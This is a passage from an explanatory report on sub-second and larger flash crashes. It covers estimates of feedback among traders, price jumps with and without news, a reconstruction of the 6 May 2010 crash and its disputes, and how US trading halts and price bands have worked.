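For sub-second crashes, the feedback that arrives almost at once matters more than the total amount. In *Event definition and the branching ratio*, Lee (2026) measured this near-immediate feedback for eight US stocks from November 2016 to December 2017.

Lee first had to correct for a fault in the public quote feed. When a price rises by a cent, a new buy quote from one exchange often reaches the feed a fraction of a millisecond before another exchange's old sell quote disappears. The feed then records one price move as two half-steps, and the model counts the second as a reaction to the first. These brief intermediate states accounted for about half of the recorded changes, and removing them lowered the median n from 0.72 to 0.54. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so this fault doesn't affect the earlier dispute.

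Even with clean data, the total, n, was unreliable. For Intel in May 2017, n was 0.18 if the model let the rate of outside events change every five minutes, and 0.74 if the rate could change only once a day. Two standard criteria for choosing between such models ranked them differently. Lee concludes that the total cannot show whether a market is near criticality.

Estimates of feedback within the first second were much more stable. In every version of Lee's model, one price move in Intel directly set off about 0.10 others within a second. The median for all eight stocks was 0.20, and the typical figure for a stock ranged from 0.10 for Bank of America to 0.45 for the retailer Target. In May 2017, the next price move was slightly more likely to reverse the last one than to continue it. Feedback this weak would rarely produce ten falls in a row within 1.5 seconds, so a crash probably needs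 unusual conditions, such as a thin order book.

Lee's data leave out the first and last half hour of trading, though, and 55% of the mini flash crashes that Desagre and colleagues found happened in those periods. Lee's data cleaning also merges price changes less than a millisecond apart, so it would remove any genuine reactions at that speed. A monthly average can also hide short periods of much stronger feedback. In the order-book model of *Extended State-dependent Hawkes Process for Limit Order Books* (2026), orders that use up liquidity can briefly push the ratio above 1 when the book is already under stress.

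Filimonov and Sornette had hoped that a rising ratio could warn of a crash. Their estimate climbed from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 during the crash of 6 May 2010, but it didn't change during a fall nine days earlier that followed news about Greek and Portuguese debt. This is only one crash and one comparison. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) found that almost all activity in the short-term electricity trading it studied was endogenous, but the ratio was only 0.0025 higher in stressed periods than in normal ones. A high ratio may therefore be normal for a market and a poor warning of a crash.

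### Price jumps with and without news

Another way to separate reactions from outside causes is to compare price jumps with news. *Stock price jumps* (Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues, 2008) defined a jump as a one-minute move more than four times the average over the previous two hours. Among about 165 US stocks, it found seven to eight jumps per stock per day but only one relevant news item every few days. Most news also had little effect. In the two minutes after a story, the chance of a jump was only about twice its usual level.

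In *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021) compared five years of prices for 300 stocks with Bloomberg stories that named the companies. They grouped price jumps that came close together, and 106,680 clusters remained after several exclusions. Of these, 1,073, or 1%, began at about the same time as news.

Volatility rises abruptly after news and then fades, while jumps without news tend to follow a gradual build-up in volatility, which then fades more slowly. According to Joulin and colleagues, the extra volatility falls roughly as 1/t after a news jump and as 1/√t after other jumps. At those rates, 100 minutes after the jump it is down to 1% of its one-minute level if there was news and 10% if there wasn't. The build-up is better evidence of feedback than the absence of news, because it doesn't depend on how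 complete the news feed is.

*Where does the criticality live* (2026) reports a similar difference among seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets. Prices showed warning signs before five of them, but not before the two that followed sudden news about tariffs.

The 1% figure probably understates the role of news. Companies publish most of their important news outside trading hours, and Marcaccioli and colleagues excluded any event in which more than 30 of the 300 stocks jumped together. *Riding Wavelets* (2024), which linked about 4.3% of jumps to news, points out that an announcement by oil-producing countries can move a whole sector without naming any company in it.

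Market-wide jumps seem to be different. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026) links more than 95% of them to news stories, although a search may find a plausible story for almost any large market move. If most of these links are real, shared news is a more likely reason for fast traders to stop absorbing orders when many companies' shares move at once.

These studies use one-minute prices, which can miss a sub-second crash. A jump without news is also not necessarily a reaction to other traders, since a fund may sell a large block of shares for reasons that no news feed reports.

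Joulin and colleagues looked for large trades behind the price jumps and found that the most extreme price moves and the largest trades were almost unrelated. They suggest that most jumps happen when the order book is nearly empty. Their result is stronger evidence against large individual trades as the cause than against large orders, because one large order can appear in the record as many small trades.

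The branching ratio has the same limitation. Filimonov and Sornette list both herding and the splitting of large orders among the things it captures. If one execution algorithm sends 50 small orders, the model can count most of the resulting cluster of price changes as reactions, even if no other program responded. A high ratio could therefore come from crowding or from a single large seller.

### Speed and amount

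Neither account of the long-term trend is secure, but both sides agree that feedback within minutes increased. Hardiman and colleagues accept this part of the 2012 result, but think that reactions which used to take longer now happen sooner, and that bursts of activity are "just as inevitable now as they were in 1998". *Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (2016) gives this view some indirect support. It reports that the probability of price jumps has been much more stable than volatility, which would be surprising if automation had greatly increased total feedback.

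If markets were equally self-exciting when people traded more slowly, automation changed the speed of feedback more than its amount. A chain of reactions that once took several minutes could now finish in under a second, with no more steps than before. Slowing the programs down would then give people time to interrupt such chains, but would not make them rarer. If the total amount of feedback also grew, some of today's chains would not have happened in a slower market.

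## Reconstructions of the larger flash crashes

The larger flash crashes show how reactions among traders can spread from one market to hundreds of securities. The best-documented example is the crash of 6 May 2010. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, had records that identified the traders. In a joint report that autumn, the two agencies traced the crash to one large automated sale at a time when traders were already nervous. Other investigators, some with equally detailed data, have disputed parts of this account.

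### A sale that sped up as prices fell

The sale was of E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, each then worth about $55,000. According to the regulators' account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. The press soon identified the company as Waddell & Reed. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in a statement, *Crash Cart*, that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

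The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. It ignored both the price and the time the sale would take. CME Group, which runs the exchange, published trading volumes that show how quickly this target rose:

| Time | Contracts traded | 9% target per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 1,330 |
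| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 2,910 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 4,460 |

The target more than tripled while prices were falling. High volume does not mean a market can absorb more selling. If two fast traders pass one contract back and forth ten times, volume rises by ten, but nobody has bought the contract to keep.

The official report also describes an earlier sale of at least this size by the same company. That time, the company combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold that many in about 20 minutes. The two days differed in other ways too, but the comparison is good evidence that the method of selling mattered.

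By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. The buyers included HFTs and other short-term traders, long-term investors, and arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between markets. But standing buy orders in the E-mini fell from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million, or fewer than 1,050 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official report.

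In the last seconds of the fall, HFTs mostly traded with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover shortly afterwards. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

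### From futures to individual shares

Arbitrageurs carried the selling into the stock market. They usually pair the E-mini with SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. If the E-mini falls to a price equivalent to $110 per SPY share while SPY still trades at $111, an arbitrageur can buy the future, sell SPY and earn about a dollar a share when the prices meet again. The purchase supports the future's price, but the sale lowers SPY's. Arbitrageurs can also sell the 500 companies' shares directly, so selling in the futures market soon leads to sell orders in hundreds of stocks.

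The worst prices in individual shares came from a second shortage of buyers. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after an unusually large price move so that staff could check what was happening. These firms stopped quoting at about the same time, and their buy orders disappeared from the order books. Falling prices also triggered small investors' stop-loss orders, which became orders to sell at whatever price was available. Many shares and exchange-traded funds therefore kept falling after 2:45, although the E-mini and SPY were already recovering.

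Some sell orders reached the lowest bids in the order book. Market makers who had to quote a price at all times had posted these bids as placeholders, at prices such as one cent a share, and never expected them to trade. At the other extreme, some buyers paid $100,000 for a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities occurred at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

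The exchanges later cancelled these trades. This helped the sellers but created a risk for anyone who bought during the crash. A trader might buy 1,000 shares at $15 and resell them at $40 a minute later. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, the trader has sold 1,000 shares without owning any, and has to buy them at the recovered price. This risk gives traders a reason not to buy when buyers are most needed.

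### What the account records add

Kirilenko and colleagues analysed E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. They identified accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding small positions, and classified the 16 most active as HFTs and the rest as market makers. They based these labels only on the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its label.

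The records support the regulators' view that the sale was important. During the fall, accounts that were building up or reducing large positions sold 33,944 more contracts than similar accounts bought. The mutual fund company's sales of about 35,000 contracts roughly equal this imbalance. Without them, long-term buying and selling would have nearly balanced, provided everyone else had behaved the same way.

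HFTs and market makers could not have absorbed the difference. Together they never held more than about 6,000 contracts, or 8% of the planned sale, on any of the four days. Traders who held larger positions for longer bought most of the excess, probably as arbitrageurs who were also selling shares.

Kirilenko and colleagues' best-known finding is that HFTs did not significantly change their behaviour as prices fell. That behaviour matters little when the order book is full, but it can make the price fall faster when the book is nearly empty. Second by second, HFTs normally buy when the price rises and sell when it falls. They also tend to take the last orders at a price just before it changes. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for 34% of the volume sold immediately to waiting buyers, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before the best buy price dropped. The pattern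 was similar on 6 May.

Shortly before the pause, HFTs quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further as they sold. These sales were less than 6% of what the mutual fund company had sold by then, but almost twice the number of buy orders left in the book at 2:45:28. HFTs therefore probably made the final stage worse.

The statistical test could also miss a change in the final seconds, because it covers the whole 808-second fall and the "hot potato" trading took up less than 2% of that time. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about whether the HFTs' trades caused the price changes, because prices and holdings affect each other. They also had no record of orders that never traded, so they could not tell how many of the missing buy orders had been filled and how many had been cancelled.

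### The dispute over the seller's algorithm

Nanex, the firm that first catalogued sub-second crashes, rejected the official account. Waddell & Reed gave Nanex its trading data. According to the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer, Nanex concluded that most of the selling came after the lowest point, that the algorithm had been "very well behaved", and that it stopped completely when prices fell sharply.

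The first of these points is consistent with the regulators' account. If the algorithm sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, it sold the other 40,000, or 53%, during the recovery.

CME Group's volume figures imply that about 454,000 E-mini contracts traded between 2:32 and 2:45, assuming an even pace in the first five-minute period, so the algorithm's sales were about 8% of volume during the fall. The firm was selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, which puts its share after 2:45 at 11% or more. Its share over the whole sale was between 9% and 10%.

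These figures fit an algorithm that targeted 9%, fell behind as prices dropped and then caught up. Nanex was probably right that it held back during the fall. But it sold $1.9 billion of futures in 13 minutes, so it cannot have stopped for long.

Nanex also argued that the seller never used orders that would trade immediately, and so did not use up the buy orders in the book. But Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which trade immediately. Some of the seller's limit orders may have done so too, since a limit order trades immediately if it matches one already waiting. More than 99% of HFTs' trades in the E-mini came from limit orders, yet nearly half of their volume came from trading against waiting orders.

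Nanex proposed instead that HFTs caused the crash by reselling the contracts aggressively. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reports the firm's claim that the trigger came at 2:42, when somebody sold $125 million of E-mini contracts and, a fraction of a second later, more than $100 million of exchange-traded funds. The futures sale was about 2,300 contracts, or just under 1% of the volume in that five-minute period. By 2:42, the mutual fund company had been selling for ten minutes. HFTs can speed up a fall by reselling contracts, but they held too few to have supplied the selling that started this one.

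### Late prices and broken links

Nanex's evidence on delayed prices is stronger. The New York Stock Exchange acknowledged that its prices had reached the public feed late, according to Chief Investment Officer's *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash*. Nanex put the longest delays at 24 seconds.

The delays were hard to detect because the feed added a timestamp only after a quote had waited in the queue. Suppose the feed shows a buyer at $50.00 on the NYSE when the best buy price there has already dropped to $49.60. A program sends its sell order to the NYSE and trades at $49.60 or lower. An accurate timestamp would let the program detect that the quote is old. Yarchive's *So that's what caused that "flash crash"*, a post on a personal blog, compares the delay to an aircraft responding late to its controls, which leads the pilot to correct too much and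 then correct the correction.

Nanex suspected that some traders had caused the delays on purpose by flooding the feed with quotes. One of its charts showed that delays appeared whenever the NYSE sent more than about 20 quotes per millisecond, and that heavy traffic in a single share delayed quotes for all shares. Princeton CITP's *Did a denial-of-service attack cause the stock-market "flash crash?"* reports, as supporting evidence, that hundreds of times that day a single share had more than 1,000 quotes from one exchange in a second. Spread evenly, 1,000 quotes a second is only one per millisecond, a twentieth of the apparent limit. Such a burst could cause a delay only if its quotes were bunched into a small part of the second or came on top of other heavy traffic, and neither would prove that the delay was deliberate.

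Delayed prices are a poor explanation for the start of the crash. The E-mini's prices do not pass through the public feed for shares, and even in Nanex's account, as Yarchive describes it, large futures sales came first and the resulting wave of share orders overloaded the feed. The delays more plausibly explain why the stock market became so disorderly, since a firm that cannot trust the prices it sees has good reason to stop trading.

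Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. Arbitrage normally lets buyers of SPY indirectly help absorb a large sale of futures. Without it, the E-mini's own buyers have to absorb the sale alone, and the price has to fall further to attract them. Arbitrage may therefore have spread the selling early in the fall, and its breakdown may have made the later part of the fall deeper.

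CME Group's figures are consistent with this, though they cover all trading, not just arbitrage. Between 2:50 and 2:55, E-mini volume was 17% lower than between 2:40 and 2:45, and SPY volume was 54% lower.

### The spoofing case

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them before they trade, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. According to the complaint, Sarao's program kept large sell orders in the E-mini book slightly above the current price and moved them as the price changed. On 6 May these orders were worth up to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

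A small push can have a large effect when few buy orders are left, so Yarchive's doubt that someone trading mere millions could cause a trillion-dollar swing is a weak objection. The timing is a bigger problem for the theory that Sarao caused the crash. According to the complaint, his program stopped at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. He had also used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash. His orders may have discouraged buyers, leaving fewer buy orders when the large sale arrived, but they were probably not the trigger. His guilty plea does not settle whether he caused the crash, since spoofing is illegal whether or not a crash follows.

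The case also shows the limits of reconstructing a crash from trading records. The regulators' 2010 report did not mention Sarao, although his orders had been placed openly in the E-mini book. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have found those orders because their records contained only completed trades. With fuller records, researchers can identify another participant, but they cannot determine what would have happened without that person. The best substitute is to compare the crash with similar days, such as the day of the earlier sale that took more than five hours, but there are very few such days.

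On the available evidence, the large sale remains the most likely trigger. It caused a crash because buyers were already scarce, and the crash spread because arbitrageurs and HFTs responded to the falling price, which also triggered trading firms' own safety pauses. Neither the order nor the interactions among traders can explain the crash alone. The order was very large, but at about 8% of trading it could not have moved prices so far if other participants had kept buying.

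### Treasury bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Two later events had no seller as important. On 15 October 2014, the yield on 10-year US Treasury bonds fell 0.16 percentage points and rose back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. Bond prices move in the opposite direction to yields, so this was an upward spike in price. A joint staff report by five US authorities, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news explained the sudden move and reversal.

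The investigators could see which kinds of firm had traded, and found that two groups had pulled back in different ways. Fast proprietary firms kept quoting near the current price but for smaller amounts. Bank dealers widened their spreads and for short periods offered nothing to sell. The order book was already thinning before the spike, and aggressive buying then met fewer and fewer sell orders. No single buyer stood out the way the mutual fund company had in 2010.

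The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, then quickly recovered most of the loss. In *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), the Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, attributed the fall to a combination of factors. One was the time of day, since London and New York were closed and few dealers were active in sterling.

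Automatic selling then added to the fall. Some of it came from investors' stop-loss orders, and some from banks that had sold options that pay out if the pound drops below a set level. These banks protected themselves by selling more pounds as the price approached that level. A bank might need to sell £10 million when the pound falls by one cent and another £20 million after the next cent. Each sale lowers the price and can force other banks to sell, even if they are all only trying to reduce their own risk.

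The committee had less complete data than the investigators of 2010. Every E-mini trade goes through one exchange, but currency trading is spread across many private platforms and direct deals between banks, and no authority has a record of all of it. The committee could identify the kinds of selling that contributed to the fall but could not say with confidence which one started it.

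## What trading halts and price limits achieved

After the crash of 6 May 2010, US regulators introduced automatic trading halts for individual shares. E-mini futures already had an automatic halt, which stopped trading for five seconds during the crash, and their price began to recover shortly afterwards.

### The five-second pause in the E-mini

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, in which each automatic sale can trigger the next. According to IFM (2011), a futures-industry training institute, Stop Logic pauses trading in a contract when stop-loss orders would otherwise trade below its "no-bust range". The exchange does not cancel trades within that range as errors.

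Suppose a contract trades at 1,060 and its no-bust range extends down to 1,054. Traders have set stop-loss orders for 1,000 contracts at 1,059, but there are buy orders for only 600 contracts between 1,059 and 1,054. A small sale at 1,059 would trigger all the stop-loss orders, and the last 400 contracts would sell below 1,054. Stop Logic pauses trading before that can happen. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place.

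CME Group (2010) credits the pause on 6 May with the recovery, because it gave traders time to supply liquidity. The timing is consistent with this explanation. When the pause began at 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders were left. The mutual fund company's algorithm by then had a target rate of about 74 contracts a second, which could have used up those orders in 14 seconds. After the pause, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew, according to FOW. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the large sale ending.

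One recovery after one pause is weak evidence that the pause caused it. The price had fallen 5% in less than five minutes, and bargain hunters might have started buying at 2:45:30 anyway. HFTs had also just sold about 2,000 contracts they no longer wanted to hold. A fair test would need similar crashes without a pause. In the order book, the spread quickly returned to normal, but the number of orders at the best five prices stayed much lower than before, according to FIA, a futures industry association.

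The pause stopped every buyer and seller of the E-mini at once. But when trading firms paused their own systems that afternoon, their buy orders for individual shares disappeared while other people's sell orders kept arriving.

A halt on one exchange has a similar weakness. From 2006 to 2015, the NYSE switched a share from automatic to manual trading when its price moved too far, but other exchanges could keep trading it. In the SEC staff paper *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, Moise and Flaherty (2017) note that the same share could then have different prices on different exchanges.

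### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

The first market-wide rule for single shares began in June 2010. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it paused for at least five minutes. Only a trade could trigger a pause, so at least one trade at an extreme price had to happen first, and a single mistaken trade could halt a share.

Limit Up-Limit Down replaced this rule in stages from April 2013. It reacts to quotes and is meant to block trades at extreme prices before they happen:

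1. **Reference price.** This is the average price of the share's trades over the previous five minutes. The operators of the public data feeds update the average continuously, but they change the official reference price only if the new average differs from it by at least 1% and the old one has applied for at least 30 seconds.
2. **Band.** Trades may take place only within a set percentage of the reference price. For shares above $3, this is normally 5% for companies in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 indexes and some heavily traded funds, and 10% for almost everything else. Cheaper shares have wider bands.
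3. **Limit state.** If the best sell price drops to the bottom of the band, a 15-second countdown begins. Trades can then take place only at that price. The countdown ends early if buyers take all the shares on offer there or the sellers cancel. The same happens in reverse at the top of the band.
4. **Pause.** If the limit state lasts the full 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on all venues. Trading restarts with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price.

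In this example, a large company's share has a reference price of $50.00, so its band runs from $47.50 to $52.50:

| What happens | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| A sale lowers the price to $49.55 in half a second (0.9%) | Nothing |
| A sale lowers the price to $48.00 in half a second (4%) | Nothing |
| A sell order is large enough to push the price down to $46.00 | Lets it trade down to $47.50 and no further |
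| The unsold shares stay on offer at $47.50, and buyers take them within 15 seconds | Starts a limit state, then allows normal trading |
| The unsold shares are still on offer after 15 seconds | Pauses trading for five minutes |
| The price slides to $48.00 over a minute, then a sale would lower it another 1.1% in half a second | Blocks trades below $47.50 |

In the last case, the five-minute average is still close to $50.00, so the band has not moved. A small crash can therefore reach the limit if the share was already falling.

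Most ultrafast extreme events are far too small to reach a 5% price band on their own. The average crash in Braun and colleagues' data was 1.39%, and the 400-millisecond fall in Goldman Sachs was 1.6%. If the number of events keeps halving each time the minimum size rises by a factor of 1.4, as it did at first in Desagre and colleagues' data, only about one event in 40 would reach 5%. Henrichs and colleagues found hundreds of sub-second events in both 2014 and 2021, when the bands were already in force for large companies.

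Price bands can stop the rarest and most damaging events, such as the collapse of BATS's shares from $15.25 to almost nothing in 2012. The bands that later applied to such shares would have stopped trading at $12.20 or higher, depending on the time of day.

Only the price band works fast enough to affect a sub-second crash. The limit state can last ten times as long as the slowest ultrafast extreme event, and the trading pause comes after the limit state.

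A one-sided crash may not start the countdown. If a sale uses up all the buy orders above $47.50 and leaves no sell order at that price, the best buy price is outside the band but the best sell price is still around $50.02. The rule calls this a straddle state. Nobody can sell to the buyers below the band, but the state has no time limit. The listing exchange can declare a pause but does not have to.

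### What changed when the bands arrived

Moise and Flaherty studied less than four months of trading after the bands covered all shares. Large companies and heavily traded funds had limit states on 28% of days and pauses on 18%. The remaining securities had both every day. They also had more than two million straddle states, of which over 4,000 lasted longer than half an hour. Many of these probably had little to do with crashes, because a rarely traded share is in a straddle state if its best buy order is 12% below its recent price, even if nobody is selling.

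Pauses were less common in large companies and more common in smaller ones under the new rule than under the 2010 rule. Hautsch and Horvath (*How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, 2017) counted 400 pauses on Nasdaq under the old rule, or roughly 12 a month, and 1,113 under the new one up to June 2014, or roughly 74 a month. They think the number increased mainly because the five-minute average is slow to follow the price.

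Some of the events happened because the bands narrowed on a schedule. During the period Moise and Flaherty studied, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. In their simulated example, a share with a reference price of $106 had a band from $95.40 to $116.60 just before 9:45 a.m. and from $100.70 to $111.30 just after. A best buy price that stayed at $99 would have been inside the band at 9:44 and outside it a minute later. Moise and Flaherty found an unusually large share of events between 9:45 and 9:50.

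The bands were also meant to reduce the number of trades that exchanges had to cancel because their prices were too far from normal. At first the bands covered only large companies and heavily traded funds, which allowed a comparison with other securities. The daily number of cancelled trades fell significantly in securities with bands, but it also fell in those without them, so something else probably caused much of the drop. Once the bands covered everything, there were more cancelled trades than under the 2010 rule.

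Moise and Flaherty conclude that the data show no reduction. But their records do not give the reason for each cancellation, so an increase in ordinary cancellations could hide a drop in extreme ones.

There is better evidence that the rule responds to the kind of event it was meant for. Most limit states ended within 15 seconds, and after a pause prices tended to return to the earlier band. This suggests a temporary shortage of orders. If news had changed the value of the shares, more prices would have stayed outside the band.

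The exchanges view the rule more favourably. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), filed on behalf of all the US stock exchanges involved, states that earlier data and studies showed that the rule dampens volatility. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2019.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

The rule's first severe test came on Monday, August 24, after a steep fall in Asian markets. There were 1,278 halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that, like SPY, hold many companies' shares. The other 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

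Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can do this only when they know what the holdings are worth and can trade them.

That morning they often could not do either with confidence. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the summary of the SEC's research note, reports that by 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists. Other venues were already trading the unopened shares, but without a price from the opening auction as a reference. The E-mini, which also helps traders value a fund, had fallen by its 5% limit and did not trade from 9:25 to 9:30.

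Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $100 at Friday's close, and shares that make up 40% of that value have not yet opened. If they open 5% lower and the other holdings are unchanged, the fund is worth $98. If they open 15% lower, it is worth $94. A cautious arbitrageur will buy only below $94, even if the fund turns out to be worth $98.

A halt then made the fund harder to price. After each pause, the auction price became the new reference price, even if the auction had few buyers. Suppose a fund worth $100 reopened at $80 with a 5% band. It would have paused again when it rose to the limit at $84. If each auction had reopened it exactly at the limit, the fund would have needed four pauses, or 20 minutes, before it could trade at $100 again. Some halts that day came within a minute of a security opening or reopening, according to the fund industry body ICI.

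The late openings do not fully explain the funds' volatility. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the halts in funds resulted from both a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity, and were more likely in funds that closely followed the S&P 500. The SEC's note reports that funds had more than 90% fewer shares on offer near the best prices than on ordinary mornings.

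Another SEC rule may have slowed arbitrage further. When a share falls far enough, anyone selling borrowed shares has to get a price above the best buy order. This restriction applied to 108 S&P 500 companies that day. An arbitrageur who wanted to buy a cheap fund and sell borrowed shares of its holdings would have had trouble making those sales.

The market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, was not triggered. SPY fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2% because it used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened on the NYSE. If the index had used current prices, the circuit breaker would probably have halted the market. Whether a halt would have helped is uncertain, because SPY reached its lowest price by 9:35 and had climbed above its opening price by 9:40. A 15-minute halt could have delayed that recovery.

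The single-share rule also gave little protection to some of the largest companies. Six of the 41 largest fell to more than 20% below Friday's close soon after opening, and only one had a trading pause. The price bands started from the opening price, so they did not count the part of each fall that happened before the opening.

### How the exchanges repaired the rule

Several rule changes dealt with poor reference prices. If a share had no opening trade, the first reference price used to be the midpoint between the best buy and sell prices. If the only orders in a $50 share were a bid at $20 and an offer at $60, the midpoint would be $40, and even a 20% band would block trades above $48. Since an amendment in April 2016, the rule has used the previous day's closing price instead.

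Another amendment, approved in January 2017, changed the reopening process. If a share reopens with no buyers or no sellers, the next reference price is the edge of the band that led to the pause.

The listing exchanges also changed their auctions. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* describes automatic extensions of halts and wider limits on the price at which a halted security can reopen. The fund company Global X reports that the exchanges standardized how they reopen trading. These changes should make repeated halts in the same fund less likely, but they can't force market makers to offer more shares on a volatile morning.

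### Effects on volatility, spreads and prices

Volatility usually falls after an extreme price move, whether or not trading stops, so a study that only compares prices before and after a halt will make the halt look useful. To avoid this problem, Hautsch and Horvath compared 1,513 trading pauses on Nasdaq with large price moves in the same companies before June 2010, when no pause rule existed. Their data also included every change to the best 20 price levels of the order book.

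In one study, trading pauses increased volatility, both beforehand and for up to 30 minutes afterwards. Some of the later increase could come from trading that the pause postponed, an effect Fama predicted in 1989. Postponement can't explain the increase before the pause, though.

The "magnet effect", which Subrahmanyam described in 1994, may explain the earlier increase. Suppose a share with a lower limit of $47.50 has dropped to $48.00, and an investor has to sell within the next few minutes. A pause would prevent the sale, so the investor sells immediately. If many investors do the same, they push the price to the limit they were worried about. Hautsch and Horvath observed higher volatility and trading volume before pauses, which is consistent with such a rush.

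The same data show other traders resisting the price move before the pause. Hautsch and Horvath think the prospect of a pause protects these traders. Someone who buys at $48.00 is less likely to lose a lot within seconds if trading will stop at $47.50. This extra resistance appeared only when the rule was in force. So the rule seems to encourage both early selling and early buying, and on balance volatility rose.

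In contrast, *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper of the EU's securities regulator, found that volatility was significantly lower after a halt. It studied European halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 securities and other instruments. European halts may work better, but the findings may also differ because the studies used different comparisons.

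The two studies agree that spreads widened after halts. An investor who has to trade just after a halt is therefore likely to get a worse price. Older work cited by Hautsch and Horvath found wider spreads for at least two hours after halts that the NYSE imposed at its own discretion.

The results for price accuracy are more favourable. On Nasdaq, traders can keep changing their orders during a pause. Hautsch and Horvath calculated the price these orders implied and found that it helped to predict where the price would settle for a time after trading resumed. The implied price moved towards its new level soon after the pause began. They conclude that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts, which makes it more plausible that a five-second pause was enough for the E-mini in 2010. Guillaumie and colleagues also found that halts did not make prices less accurate.

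Brogaard and Roshak, cited by Hautsch and Horvath, found that pauses on Nasdaq made extreme price moves smaller but also caused prices to underreact. A 5% limit delays an accurate price if news has lowered a company's value by 15%, but it prevents bad trades if a large order has met a thin order book. An older study of NYSE halts by Bhattacharya and Spiegel found this difference in later prices, which tended to keep moving in the same direction after halts for news and to reverse after halts for an imbalance of orders.

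When the price reaches the limit, an automatic rule can't distinguish a fall caused by news from one that happened without any. The 15-second limit state helps a little, since buyers are more likely to return within seconds when there is no news. The rule also treats a sudden fall the same way whether one large seller or many interacting programs caused it, so the results of halts provide little evidence about which cause is more common.

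### Overnight trading in 2026

Major US exchanges began trading shares overnight on 6 December 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *US stock markets launch overnight trading*, 2026). The session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. New York time. Overnight trading through brokers and private venues had made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter (ABC News, *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday*, 2026), so overnight order books will probably be thin.

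The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved separate price bands for these hours, due to begin the same day. They are much wider than the daytime bands and stay fixed all night. The lower limit is 20% below either the official closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. The upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $50 and drops to $46 by 7:45, it can trade overnight between $36.80 and $60.

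Each limit must also be at least $3 from its reference price if the share closed at $1 or more. This makes the band wider than 20% for shares below $15. A $10 share can fall 30%, and a share at $3 or less has no effective lower limit, because $3 below its price is zero or less. For shares that closed under $1, the minimum distance is $1, so they have no effective lower limit either.

Overnight, shares can't trade outside the price band. Reaching a limit does not trigger an automatic pause, because exchanges expect too few orders at night for a reliable reopening auction. The listing exchange may halt a share if it thinks the band is preventing a fair price, but the share then stays halted for the rest of the session.

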